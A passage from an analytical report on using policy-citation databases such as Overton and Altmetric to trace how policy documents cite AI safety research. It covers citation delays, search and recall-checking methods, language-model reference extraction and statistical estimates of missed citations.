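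Some technical papers may reach policymakers through other research. Asatani and colleagues found that 71.2% of information science papers were within three steps of a document from an intergovernmental organisation, counting each citation as one step. This is weak evidence of influence, because they followed citations in both directions. A paper that cites a famous study cited in a World Bank document would be two steps away from that document, even if nobody had read the paper.

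### Why recent papers have so few citations

Policy citations take years to accumulate. The percentages below come from the yearly counts that Fang and colleagues give for all fields together.

| Year of publication | Approximate age in June 2020 | Share with a policy citation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10 years | 6.47% |
| 2013 | 7 years | 5.46% |
| 2016 | 4 years | 3.44% |
| 2017 | 3 years | 2.68% |
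| 2018 | 2 years | 1.79% |
| 2019 | 1 year | 0.78% |

Papers about a year old were only an eighth as likely to have a policy citation as those from 2010, and three-year-old papers were about two-fifths as likely. The table compares different sets of papers rather than following the same papers as they age, so the 2010 papers might have had a higher rate for other reasons, such as their mix of subjects. But the rate falls with each successive publication year, and a delay between publication and policy citation is by far the simplest explanation.

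This is a serious problem for AI safety, where many of the main papers are one to three years old. If computing papers followed the same pattern as the rest, only about 0.2% of those a year old would have a policy citation. A group with 100 such papers should expect none. A funder comparing a research agenda from 2022 with one from 2025 should count only the citations each received in, say, its first 18 months.

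AI policy may move faster than this. Asatani and colleagues found that the average time from publication to first citation by an intergovernmental organisation was one to two years in most fields, well below the maternity unit's median of three and a half years. But the true average is longer, because their data cover only 2015 to 2023 and leave out papers first cited later. A paper published in 2021, for example, counts only if it was cited within about two years.

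They also found that the delay shrank for all researchers working on Covid, so governments can use research quickly in an emergency. Nobody seems to have measured the delay for AI papers separately, so it is unknown whether governments have treated AI with similar urgency.

For AI papers, the measured delay between publication and policy citation also depends on which publication date is used. If a paper appears on arXiv in January 2023, a ministry cites it in January 2025 and a journal publishes it in June 2025, the delay is two years counted from the preprint but minus five months counted from the journal article.

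### Which AI topics attract policy citations?

The closest study of an AI subfield is *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang found 1,223 policy citations in Overton to 21,104 papers from three leading language processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), or about six citations per 100 papers. Language processing is probably one of the branches of AI that Overton covers best, because ACL registers its papers with Crossref.

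Zhang had a language model, GPT-4o, assign each paper to one of 25 topics. Three researchers checked 100 of the labels and judged none of them irrelevant, though a better one was sometimes available. Zhang then calculated a score for each topic:

- Policy score = average policy citations per paper on the topic ÷ average policy citations per paper overall

A score of 2 means that papers on the topic have twice the usual number of policy citations. Ethics, bias and fairness scored highest, followed by language modelling. Interpretability and the topic covering datasets and evaluation also scored above average. Both matter for AI safety, though much of the work on them is unrelated to it. Topics about the structure of language, such as word formation, scored below average.

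Policy documents cite ethics, bias and fairness more than any other topic, but the topic came last in patents and below average in academic citations. Ranking topics by academic citations would therefore hide its prominence in policy documents. Across all 25 topics, the correlation between academic and policy scores was only 0.25, but it rose to 0.60 when Zhang left out ethics.

One heavily cited paper can greatly raise a topic's score. A topic with 400 papers would need about 23 policy citations to match the overall average. If a single paper had 46, the topic would score 2, twice the average, even if policy documents cited none of the other 399. Zhang reports no separate result for AI safety, so the study doesn't show whether policy documents cite safety papers more or less than papers on bias.

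Asatani and colleagues also looked at AI, as part of a larger group of papers on data science. They used the citations between 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations to sort them into 23 groups. The group for data science and AI had 4,620 papers, or 2% of the total, and its share was growing. Its most-cited authors include Ines Mergel, who studies digital government, Rob Kitchin, a geographer who writes about smart cities, and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of digital ethics. The ten leading institutions were all universities, with no AI company among them. The "data science and AI" group is therefore not a measure of technical AI research.

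Policy citations were less concentrated in data science and AI than in climate modelling. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the cited scientists accounted for 30% of the cited papers, compared with 3.5% of those in data science and AI. Many leading climate scientists had written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and AI had no equivalent body during the period studied. The data end in 2023, before the first full *International AI Safety Report*, so AI citations may have become more concentrated since.

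Across all subjects combined, papers were much more likely to be cited in policy documents if their authors' earlier work had been. A new paper's chance of being cited exceeded 10% when any of its authors had at least eight earlier papers with policy citations. A safety researcher with no such record may get fewer policy citations than an established adviser for equally useful work.

### Where does the cited research come from?

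Governments take most of their foreign evidence from rich countries. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) analysed 1.24 million government documents from Overton, published between 2000 and 2024. Each cited at least one piece of research or another policy document. Of the 3.5 million scholarly works they cited, 43% had at least one author at an American institution. The American lead that Cabral and Salles-Filho found in AI is therefore normal for policy documents generally.

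Poorer countries relied heavily on policy documents from other countries. In African government documents, only 13.2% of references to policy sources were to domestic ones, compared with 73% for a group of mainly Western European countries that included Canada and Australia but not the United States. In the data, 30 countries had no policy documents that another government had cited.

Overton probably exaggerates this pattern because it holds more documents from rich countries and often misses references to local research in languages other than English. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger add that a foreign document is more likely to enter their data if a document already in Overton cites it. The included documents from poorer countries may therefore be mainly ones written for donors and other international readers.

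About 52% of the documents cited other policy documents but no scholarly work. Governments could therefore learn about safety research from an American or British report on AI without citing the original papers.

Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger estimated a 53% probability that a document about technology cites scholarly work. They left out documents with no references, so their estimate doesn't conflict with Murat and colleagues' finding that only 4.7% of government documents cite such work. Their technology category also covers far more than AI.

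### Has anyone studied AI safety research specifically?

No published study seems to have taken a list of AI safety papers and measured how often policy documents cite them. The closest studies either count safety papers without tracking their use in policy or cover AI research in policy as a whole. Tran and colleagues' study of comments to American agencies is close in subject, but it doesn't cover what the agencies themselves cited.

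*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies 438 papers on safety and reliability from universities and 255 from AI companies, published between January 2020 and March 2025. This list is a suitable starting point for tracing policy citations, since the study measures only the papers' academic citations. The company papers are mostly about alignment and testing models, with little on policy and governance. If policy documents cite them at the same rate as other computing research, few of them will appear in a policy-citation database.

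At the 0.93% average for mathematics and computer science, about six of the 693 papers would have a policy citation. The paper divides safety research into eight categories, so most categories would have one cited paper or none, which is too few to rank them. Safety papers may be cited more often than average, since governments have set up institutes to work on the subject. But many of these papers are recent, and Overton can't match those that are only on arXiv, so the recorded number could also be lower than six.

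## What does a recorded citation show about influence on policy?

A correct recorded citation shows that a policy document mentions a piece of research. It doesn't show whether the document relies on the research, whether it would have been different without the research, or whether anyone acted on the document. Reading the document can often settle the first question, but the other two usually require evidence from outside it.

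### Four claims about one citation

Suppose a ministry publishes a report recommending that companies test AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and the report cites a paper on how to run such tests. If a foundation that funded the paper says the paper influenced policy, the foundation could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would support it | Does a database provide this? |
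|---|---|---|
| The report mentions the paper | The reference itself | Yes, if the match is correct |
| The report's authors used the paper | A passage that relies on its findings | Sometimes, by showing the passage or linking to the report |
| The paper changed the report | Earlier drafts, or testimony from the people who wrote it | No |
| The report changed what anyone did | Signs that companies ran tests they would otherwise have skipped | No |

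The last two claims are hard to support because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The ministry may have already decided to recommend testing and then looked for a paper to cite. The companies may have already been running the tests for years.

*Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways policymakers use research. Instrumental use means applying research directly to a problem, such as by copying a paper's testing method into a ministry's guidance. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand an issue. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position they already hold. The footnote citing the paper could look the same in all three cases.

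Newson and colleagues examined 86 documents on childhood obesity produced by the government of New South Wales between 2000 and 2015. A 2012 plan among them described a programme for overweight children as adapted from an existing one, and cited research on the original. That is good evidence that research changed the policy. The plan also cited a 1988 study to support a remark that parents' involvement matters. A database would count one citation in each case, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the 1988 study had influenced anything.

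### What do policy documents do with the research they cite?

Yu, Murat and colleagues (2023) tried to answer this question for policy documents on all subjects. They sampled 885 records from Altmetric's August 2020 data, taking up to five from each source. They discarded 256, mostly because the document had disappeared or wasn't a policy document, and coded the other 629.

The research appeared in a reference list in 72.3% of these records and in a footnote or endnote in another 19%. Only four records involved a hyperlink. These figures cover only the mentions that Altmetric detected, so they probably understate how often policy documents mention research informally.

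Documents drew on a paper's conclusions more than on any other part (15.9%). Of the mentions, 47.4% came in passages that explained a concept or argued a case, and 22.6% in reviews of existing work. Only 3.8% came in the sections that set out results and proposed measures, where a direct effect on policy would be easiest to see.

Yu and colleagues also inferred why each document mentioned the research.

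| Inferred motive | Share of records |
|---|---|
| To support an argument | 41.2% |
| To credit the source of something, such as data or an idea | 21.0% |
| To give background or suggest further reading | 18.3% |
| To build on the research, for example as the basis for new conclusions | 7.5% |
| Unclear | 11.6% |

The researchers conclude that policy mentions can reflect the impact of research on policymaking, because most documents make real use of its content. The results support the claim that policy authors use much of what they cite, but they are much weaker evidence that research changes what those authors write. Only 7.5% of mentions clearly built on the research. The most common single motive, at 30.4%, was to back up an argument by listing relevant work, which is also what someone would do to justify a decision already made.

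The coders had to judge motives from the text alone, which was difficult. In a trial with 100 records, they agreed on the motive in only 71%, even after revising their categories. They discussed the disagreements and clarified the categories before coding the full sample.

*From Evidence to Impact* (2026) examines citations in clinical guidelines on diabetes. Of its records, 13.6% were "token citations", meaning that the research was in the reference list but the coders couldn't find where the document used it. "Hidden citations", where the text credits research without formally citing it, were also common. Research with more hidden citations tended to have more impact on patients and carers, according to experts' ratings, while token citations were associated with scientific impact.

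A policy-citation database will count a token citation but may miss a hidden one. This problem may be greater in AI policy than in medicine. Newson and colleagues expected citations to be most closely linked to impact in clinical guidelines, which are usually based on a formal appraisal of the evidence. Few AI policy documents follow such a strict process.

A citation can even record a decision not to use the research. When the British maternity researchers read the 188 documents Overton returned, they found 14 that cited their unit's articles only in lists of excluded evidence. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* explains that some articles were excluded because they studied the wrong population or outcome for the document's purpose. If a government review of AI evaluations cited a paper only to explain why it was excluded, that citation could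 likewise add to the paper's count.

### Why it is harder to see how governments use research

Most government documents refer to outside sources, but often in ways that make it hard for software to show how the documents used those sources. Zheng and Liu (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Distributional Characteristics of Policy Citation Behaviors*, sampled 200 climate policy publications from Overton and obtained 181. They searched each one by hand for footnotes, links and other marks that cited an outside source.

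| | Governments | Think tanks | Intergovernmental bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents examined | 92 | 55 | 34 |
| Any citation mark | 80.4% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| Footnotes | 54.3% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| Hyperlinks | 42.4% | 41.8% | 55.9% |
| Bibliography | 19.6% | 50.9% | 26.5% |
| Source notes beside figures, tables or boxes | 22.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% |

The 80.4% for governments is much higher than the share of government documents in which Overton records a reference to research. One reason is that Zheng and Liu counted marks pointing to any outside source, including laws, statistics and news stories. They also looked only at formal publications on climate, on which governments publish a lot of evidence.

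The row for bibliographies matters most for judging influence, because Overton looks for the passage that uses a reference only in documents with a clear bibliography. About a fifth of these government documents had one, compared with half of the think-tank documents. If AI policy documents follow the same pattern, Overton will more often show how a think tank used a safety paper than how a government did.

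Research influence is even harder to trace in laws and regulations, which mostly set out what people must do and rarely cite the research behind them. Suppose a new law requires AI developers to test their models, and the idea came from a safety paper cited in a parliamentary committee's report. The paper would get one citation from the report but none from the law. If a think tank's commentary on the law cited the paper in passing, that would add another. The paper's citation count would then leave out its most important effect and give the commentary as much weight as the committee's report.

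Parliamentary records can show how research reached decision-makers. In one New South Wales inquiry, a research centre's submission discussed the links between children's surroundings and obesity, and the committee's report then cited the centre's work. Newson and colleagues could trace this connection because parliament keeps written submissions and records of witness testimony. They seldom found such evidence in other kinds of document.

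### Do counts agree with other measures of influence?

Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's citation counts with outcomes that researchers reported themselves and with grades from expert panels. Both comparisons gave mixed results. Adie runs Overton, and its parent company funded the study.

The correlation with self-reported outcomes was 0.42 overall but varied widely between funders. It was 0.66 for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds computer science, and 0.63 for the Medical Research Council. It was 0.26 for the funder of arts research and 0.22 for the funder of environmental research.

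The correlation of 0.66 is less encouraging for AI than it sounds, because fewer than 5% of the engineering council's 17,799 projects had reported any policy outcome. When almost every project has none, a few unusual ones can produce a high correlation. If 999 of 1,000 projects had no reported outcomes and no policy citations, and the other had 20 outcomes and 50 citations, the correlation would be a perfect 1 solely because of that one project. A similar effect may explain the correlations of 0.98 for mechanical engineering and 0.76 for drama and theatre studies.

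For the comparison with expert grades, Szomszor and Adie used the 2014 Research Excellence Framework. Universities had submitted 6,637 case studies of their research's effects outside academia, and panels graded each with up to four stars. The published results don't give grades for individual case studies. Szomszor and Adie therefore worked with each university's results in each subject, and compared two figures:

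- The share of its case studies that received four stars.
- The share of the papers behind them that ranked among the most cited in policy documents, for their subject and year.

The study used three definitions of "most cited": the top 1%, 10% and 25%. The table gives the highest of the three correlations for several subjects.

| Subject | Highest correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
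| Economics | 0.52 | Yes |
| Education | 0.46 | Yes |
| Computer science | 0.30 | Yes |
| Politics and international studies | 0.26 | No |
| Clinical medicine | 0.25 | No |
| Law | 0.16 | No |

Of the 36 subjects, 15 had at least one significant correlation. Some of these results could be flukes, because chance alone would make four or five of the study's 89 correlations look significant. But about two dozen were significant, so there is probably a real link in some fields. In computer science the link was weak. The correlation was 0.30, so one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The results for politics and law, the subjects closest to AI governance, give little reason to treat a citation count as a substitute for expert judgement.

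This was a harsh test of policy citations, because the panels judged every kind of impact. A computing department could earn four stars for software that companies used, without influencing any government. Only 406 of the case studies matched a search for phrases about policy outcomes or policy influence. Szomszor and Adie would have preferred to test only case studies about policy, but they didn't have the individual grades this required.

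The test may also have been too lenient, because the policy citations listed as evidence in the case studies may have led some panels to give higher grades. The grades and the citations would then agree partly because the citations had influenced the grades.

### Influence that leaves no citation

Researchers can change policy without gaining a citation. A safety researcher might spend a year working in a ministry and write its testing rules from experience, or talk a minister out of a bad proposal over the phone. Such work could account for a large part of research's influence in AI, where governments have hired researchers to work in their own safety and security institutes.

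Documents can also use research without citing it. *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2025) suggests that officials may leave out academic references to keep a document clear. Newson and colleagues found government plans that quoted obesity figures without a source, and one whose authors said only that they had done "significant research". Some documents cited a commissioned review but none of the studies in it. Of the 27 documents that did cite peer-reviewed obesity research, six weren't publicly available, so no database could have collected them.

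Research often reaches governments through someone else's summary. *How does scientific research influence policy* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined policy documents about AI and found that international organisations act as intermediaries. Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* adds that policy documents quite often cite a news story or blog post about research instead of the research itself.

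Newson and colleagues therefore think that citation rates probably understate how much research governments use, but a funder can't assume this is true for every group. A count may understate the influence of a group that advises officials in private and receives no citations, and overstate the influence of a group with a famous paper that dozens of reports mention in their introductions.

### Are the counts worth having?

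The best argument for counting policy citations is that anyone can check them. A researcher who claims to have changed a minister's mind may be right, but a foundation usually has no way to find out. If the researcher says a ministry's report cites a paper, the foundation can open the report and read the passage. Counts can also reveal uses that the researchers didn't know about, which interviews with them would miss.

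A post introducing Overton on the website of UPEN, a network of universities that work with policymakers, argues that assessments of policy impact have "too many stories and not enough data". It accepts that impact is probably impossible to measure objectively. Adie (2024) also accepts that assessors should focus on qualitative analysis, but thinks numbers can help to back up claims, track change and decide where experts should spend their time. The last of these seems the most useful for AI safety. An expert can use a list of 40 citing documents to decide what to read first, even if half turn out to mention the research only in passing.

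Citation counts are also more useful for comparing research within a field than across fields. Hicks (2023) compared how different kinds of professional documents refer to journal articles, and argued that citation counts show a field's influence only to the extent that the field engages with that kind of document. A funder could reasonably compare two groups that study AI regulation and publish in similar journals. Comparing either with a group that works on interpretability would mostly show that policy documents discuss regulation more than the inner workings of models.

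Even within a field, a higher citation count may partly reflect habit. Two obesity papers were each cited in eight of the 86 New South Wales documents, and Newson and colleagues couldn't see why policy writers had preferred them to similar papers. Newson's team suspects that some writers cited papers because earlier documents had used them to support similar statements. Asatani and colleagues found that researchers' earlier policy citations also predict later ones, so an early lead in citations could grow even if newer work were more useful.

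Overton includes documents from think tanks, which is a more serious problem for anyone who treats a citation as a sign of government influence. Overton replies that think tanks influence policy even though they don't make it, and this is a fair reason to collect their documents.

But including them also makes the count easier to manipulate, because an institute can write the research and also publish the policy document that cites it. UNU's *Tracking research policy impact* describes searching for the university's own publications that the database classes as policy documents. Suppose an AI think tank publishes ten short briefs, each citing the same six papers by its staff. If Overton collects the briefs, the papers gain 60 citations, even if no one in government has read them. Szomszor and Adie acknowledge that academic citation counts have already distorted researchers' behaviour, and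 policy citations could do the same if funders began to reward them. Counting self-citations separately would remove the simplest form of this manipulation, but it wouldn't catch two friendly organisations citing each other.

Overton concedes many of these points. Overton's *Behind the numbers* tells users to treat the data as "indicators, not metrics" and to choose which types of document to include. It says that a single citation may be background, an accident or critical to the final legislation. The company says it generally avoids comparing institutions directly, and especially academics. Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* is more permissive. It puts qualitative uses first, such as finding possible case studies, but says the data can also be used to assess a grant, a research group or an individual academic.

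*Behind the numbers* also says that larger counts are generally safer, since thousands of citing documents probably mean something even if one may not. Larger counts do reduce the effect of random errors, but they can still consist mostly of passing mentions. AI safety research will seldom have thousands of policy citations anyway. Metrics Toolkit's *Policy Mentions*, an independent guide, is stricter and says that nobody should use policy mentions as a direct measure of a work's effect on practice.

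When there are only a few citations, a funder can read every citing document, which follows Overton's advice to put qualitative evidence first. Suppose three government reports cite a paper on AI testing. The funder might find that one report bases its recommendation on the paper, another mentions it as background, and the third lists it among studies that didn't meet its criteria. Reporting these findings would be more honest than claiming three cases of policy impact, and more useful to whoever decides on the next grant.

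## How can someone trace a body of AI safety work more completely?

The best method is to list the works and search for each one in several ways. A DOI search alone will miss most citations to arXiv-only papers, company reports and forum posts, but searching the full text of policy documents can recover some of them. To estimate how many citations are still missing, someone has to read a sample of policy documents and compare their references with the database's records.

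### Listing the works

The researchers' own records are the best place to start. As *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* explains, the British maternity unit required its staff to report every article on publication. A Scopus search for the code of the unit's first grant found only 17 of 74 articles, and returned 19 from an unrelated grant with the same code. For the second grant, it found 27 of 34, because newer articles described their funding in more detail. But Scopus also found five articles missing from the unit's records, so using both sources gives a more complete list.

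An AI institute's annual report may already list most of its work. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a London institute that studies AI governance, has one section for publications, reports and working papers and another for other outputs. Some of the work it describes appeared on other organisations' websites, including an American think tank's, so a search for documents published by GovAI could miss it.

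The report also mentions work that no citation search would find. One researcher was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and other staff went on secondment to a British ministry and the OECD. Anyone assessing the institute should list such work separately.

OpenAlex is useful for filling gaps, but it is also incomplete. UNU found that several of its institutes had no entry there. Its staff found thousands more policy documents by adding records from Crossref and searching by institution name.

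Each entry in the list needs every version of the work, since a policy document may cite any of them. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, the literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, the entry would include:

- the journal article's DOI
- the arXiv number, and the DOI that arXiv derives from it
- any earlier titles
- the web address of each copy
- both spellings of the first author's surname, which sometimes has an accent (Gyevnár)

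### Searching by DOI

Overton users can paste a list of DOIs into its scholarly article search and then open the policy documents that cite those articles. Overton's *Search using DOIs* gives the steps.

Overton's *Has my work been cited in Policy?* explains that the database shows only scholarly works it has found cited in policy. If a paper doesn't appear, Overton has no recorded citation to it. Users can save the search and get weekly or monthly emails about new citations.

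Anyone with a short list should also search for each DOI separately, because the Virginia Tech team's batch search left out some results. The next step is to repeat the search in Altmetric.

Very heavily cited papers take more work to trace. On UNU's trial account, Overton's API listed at most about 150 citing documents per query, although it gave complete totals. UNU's staff got around this limit by querying one source at a time and merging the results. Few AI safety papers are likely to reach it.

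### Searching the text of policy documents

Full-text search is the main way to find citations that appear in Overton's documents but that Overton hasn't matched to a work. It doesn't depend on Crossref, so it can find a title even if the paper is only on arXiv.

When the maternity researchers searched Overton by title, they found all but one of the documents from their DOI search and nothing new. But all their articles were in journals, where DOI searches work well. Title searches should be far more useful for a list full of preprints.

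A researcher can start by searching the full text of policy documents for the exact title in quotation marks. This would miss the misspelt footnote in the earlier example, which cited "AI Saftey for Everyone", but a search for the authors' names would find it. Overton lets users set how many words may separate two search terms, so `"Gyevnar Kasirzadeh"~3` finds the two surnames, in that order, with up to three words between them. The footnote has only "and A." between the names, so it would match.

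Overton treats accented letters as different from plain ones, so the search is worth repeating with "Gyevnár". Both searches would miss a document that cites the paper as "Gyevnar et al.", but a search for the first author's surname and a word from the title might find it.

Some other searches are worth trying:

- **The arXiv number.** A full-text search may find documents that print the number. It's best to test this first on a document known to contain one.
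- **A distinctive term.** If a group invented the name of a test or a type of risk, documents that use the name may be drawing on its work. Other researchers may have adopted the term too, so each result needs checking.
- **The organisation's name.** This finds documents that credit an institute without citing a particular paper. UNU's staff warn that short acronyms produce many irrelevant results. "METR", the name of an American group that tests AI models, is also the Polish word for metre.
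- **The website.** Overton's "Domain" field finds documents that cite a particular website.

The last of these is probably the best way to find citations to forum posts and system cards. A search for the Alignment Forum's domain should return few enough documents that the user can open them and see which posts they cite, but a search for arXiv's domain would return documents on subjects from astronomy to economics. Overton allows only one field per query, so a user can't combine the domain with words from a title. Filtering by topic or source may shorten the list.

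These searches cover only documents that Overton has collected, so someone has to search the website of any important organization it doesn't include.

### Following reports into other reports

Citations to a think tank's report need a separate search because Overton records them as policy-to-policy citations. Overton's *Search for policy to policy citations* describes the "Cites policy from source" filter, which finds every document that cites a chosen organisation's reports. The "Excluding source" filter then removes the organisation's citations to itself. For a single report, the user can open its record and follow the link to the documents that cite it.

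The same data can show how a paper reached a government indirectly. Suppose a think tank cites a paper on testing AI models, and a ministry then cites the think tank's report. In *Using Overton for annual results reporting*, Hart explains how to find these second-order citations. The user lists the documents that cite the paper, keeps those that other policy documents cite, and opens those other documents.

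These chains grow quickly. Policy documents that cited the maternity unit's research had received 671 citations from later policy documents, 474 of them from organisations other than the one behind the cited document. UNU's staff found that following citations one step further increased their total roughly tenfold. They also had to keep a list of documents they had already followed, because policy documents sometimes cite each other in loops.

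Totals like these are very weak evidence of influence. The ministry may have cited the think tank's report for a statistic about jobs, while the report cites the paper only in a chapter on testing. A chain is worth reporting only if the ministry used the part of the report that relied on the paper, and checking this means reading both the ministry's document and the report.

Cao and colleagues also separate direct from indirect routes in their study of AI policy documents. Funders should do the same, because a total that combined direct and second-order citations would not show how many documents cite the research itself.

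### Opening each document

The maternity study has a good procedure for checking results. One researcher opened every document, searched it for the first author's name or key words from the title, and copied out the passage that used the article. If a link was dead, the researcher looked for an archived copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

The study excluded documents that didn't cite the article, documents that nobody could find, and most articles in academic journals. It also merged translations, copies on different websites, separately published chapters and successive editions, keeping the earliest date. These steps reduced Overton's 188 results to 115, so a funder who reported the original number would have overstated the count by 63%.

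Some documents will be impossible to check. Dead links were one reason Zheng and Liu ended up with fewer climate documents than they had sampled. A report on AI safety citations should list unavailable documents separately, since the citations in them may be real.

### Checking recall by hand

A researcher can take a fixed set of AI policy documents as a sample, list every reference in them, and check which of those references the database recorded.

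To find out which policy documents Overton lacks, a researcher needs a sample from outside it. Zheng and Liu sampled from Overton itself, in proportion to the number of documents from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental bodies. That suited their study of how documents cite their sources, but it can't show what Overton is missing. A researcher could instead choose recent reports from the websites of AI security institutes, parliamentary committees, ministries, international bodies and think tanks before looking at the database. A minimum number from each type of organisation would prevent think tanks, which cite more research, from dominating the results.

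For each reference, the researcher records the type of publication, whether the database holds the policy document, and whether the database recorded the citation. References to think-tank reports will be in Overton's policy-to-policy data, so the researcher needs to check both sets of citations. The invented results below are for 30 documents, of which the database holds 24.

| Type of work cited | References in all 30 documents | References in the 24 it holds | Recorded | Recall in documents it holds | Recall overall |
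|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 300 | 240 | 216 | 90% | 72% |
| Conference paper | 90 | 70 | 28 | 40% | 31% |
| arXiv-only paper | 120 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| Think-tank report | 60 | 45 | 27 | 60% | 45% |
| Company report or forum post | 30 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 600 | 480 | 276 | 58% | 46% |

The two recall columns show that Overton misses more references to journal articles because of missing documents (60) than because of failed matches (24), so asking Overton to add sources would help most for these articles. For arXiv-only papers, adding documents would make almost no difference.

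The results can also help correct some citation counts. If a group's journal articles have 36 recorded citations and overall recall is 72%, the true number is probably around 50. The same calculation for arXiv-only papers would multiply every recorded citation by 24, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly. Full-text search is a better guide for those papers.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a database's recall. If the database records 30 of 40 sampled references, its estimated recall is 75%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The uncertainty is even greater than this range suggests, because references in the same document tend to be recorded or missed together.

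### Can AGORA supply the documents?

AGORA is a free collection of AI laws, regulations and standards, with the full text of each. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* how teams at Georgetown and Purdue built it. People screen each document for relevance, and two annotators then label its contents using 77 codes for things such as risks, harms and types of rule.

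AGORA would be a poor sample for the check by hand, because laws seldom cite research and AGORA's rules leave out some of the text most likely to do so. Screeners don't treat a document as being about AI if it mentions AI only in a bill's "findings of Congress" or in the explanation that an American agency publishes alongside a new regulation. Lawmakers and agencies give their reasons in these sections and might mention a study there. Annotators also consider only the operative text, the part with legal force.

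AGORA began with a strong American bias, with federal laws and regulations, or parts of them, making up 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents in July 2024. It has since grown a lot, and Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

AGORA is better used as a list of decisions to investigate. A researcher could use its codes to help find laws on testing AI models, for example, then look for the committee report, impact assessment or consultation response behind each law and add those documents to the sample.

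Mylius and colleagues used a language model to label the documents by the risks they cover. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre involved in AGORA, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. This labelling could help someone find documents about a particular safety problem, but it doesn't extract references.

### Can language models extract the references?

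A language model could do much of the tedious work of listing 600 references, but no published study seems to have measured how accurately language models extract references from policy documents. The nearest evidence comes from academic writing in law, the humanities and social science, which presents some of the same problems, especially references in footnotes.

In *Digging Up Citations*, Foppiano and Boulanger (2026) tested GROBID, a widely used program that extracts references from PDFs. It uses older machine-learning methods rather than a large language model. They ran it on four articles with references in footnotes and checked how well it recovered authors' surnames, journal titles and dates. They then trained a version for footnotes and repeated the test.

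| Detail extracted | Recall, standard version | Recall, footnote version | Precision, footnote version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's surname | 23% | 60% | about 76% |
| Journal title | 27% | 73% | about 60% |
| Publication date | 21% | 71% | about 92% |

The last column is calculated from their other results. The standard version's precision was 89% to 94%, so it was usually right about the few references it found. The footnote version found far more, but about two in five of the journal titles it extracted were wrong. These figures come from only four articles and measure individual details rather than whole citations.

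*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello, 2026) tested language models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and several smaller ones. The larger models were highly reliable at finding references in a document but had more trouble splitting each reference into fields such as author, title and year, particularly in documents with messy layouts. GROBID did best on English journal articles, while the strongest language models outperformed it on a mostly German collection with more varied layouts. Zhu and colleagues recommend GROBID for tidy documents and language models for those with many footnotes or several languages.

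The results are encouraging, but even in the German collection, only 32 of 351 documents had references in footnotes. All 100 English documents had an ordinary reference list at the end. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the models would handle an English government report with 200 footnotes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Language models may also invent claims about legal texts if nothing ties their answers to the source, according to *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of answering questions about AI policy. To guard against invented references, the user can ask the model to copy each reference word for word with its page number, then use an ordinary program to check that the same words appear on that page. This check doesn't catch missed references, so someone still has to read a few documents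 in full and count the references the model missed.

The full reference normally appears before an abbreviation such as "ibid." ("the same source as before"), so a count of the works cited would already include it. These abbreviations matter more to someone collecting every passage that uses a paper.

After extracting the titles, the user should look up each one in OpenAlex, arXiv and Crossref. Searching only Crossref would reproduce the gap that the exercise is meant to measure.

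### Estimating missed citations from two databases

Two databases can give a rough estimate of how many citations both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. The formula is:

- N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here N is the estimated true number of citations, n1 and n2 are the numbers each database found, and m is the number both found.

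Suppose Overton has 60 citations to a group's papers, Altmetric has 15, and 12 are in both. Overton found 12 of Altmetric's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the citations, the total would be 75 (60 × 15 ÷ 12). Together, the databases found 63 different citations (60 + 15 − 12), so an estimated 12 are missing from both.

For AI safety research, this estimate is probably too low. The method assumes that every citation could appear in either database, but neither database can record a citation to a forum post, and both depend on Crossref to identify written references. If policy documents also cited the group's arXiv-only papers 45 times without linking to them, the true total would be 120. The formula would still give 75, because those 45 citations don't affect any of its three numbers.

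It also assumes that a citation's chance of being in one database is unrelated to its chance of being in the other. In practice, both databases find a tidy reference to a journal article more easily than a garbled one. Suppose there are 100 citations, and half are easy to detect.

| | True citations | Overton | Altmetric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard to detect | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
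| Total | 100 | 55 | 25 | 19 |

The estimate is 55 × 25 ÷ 19, or about 72, well short of 100.

Other problems raise the estimate. If the databases collect documents from different organisations, they will share fewer citations, and a smaller m makes N larger. False matches and duplicates also inflate N. The maternity study initially found 188 documents in Overton and 71 in Altmetric, with 43 in both, which gives an estimate of 310. After checking, there were 115 from Overton and 19 more from Altmetric, for a total of 134. If all 43 shared documents passed the checks, Altmetric had 62 and the estimate falls to 166, so about 32 would be missing from both databases.

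The value of N also changes a lot if the databases share a few more or fewer citations. In the first example, N would be 90 if they shared 10 citations and 64 if they shared 14. The method is therefore best used only for journal articles, after someone has removed the false matches, and even then a manual check is better evidence.

### What a report should state

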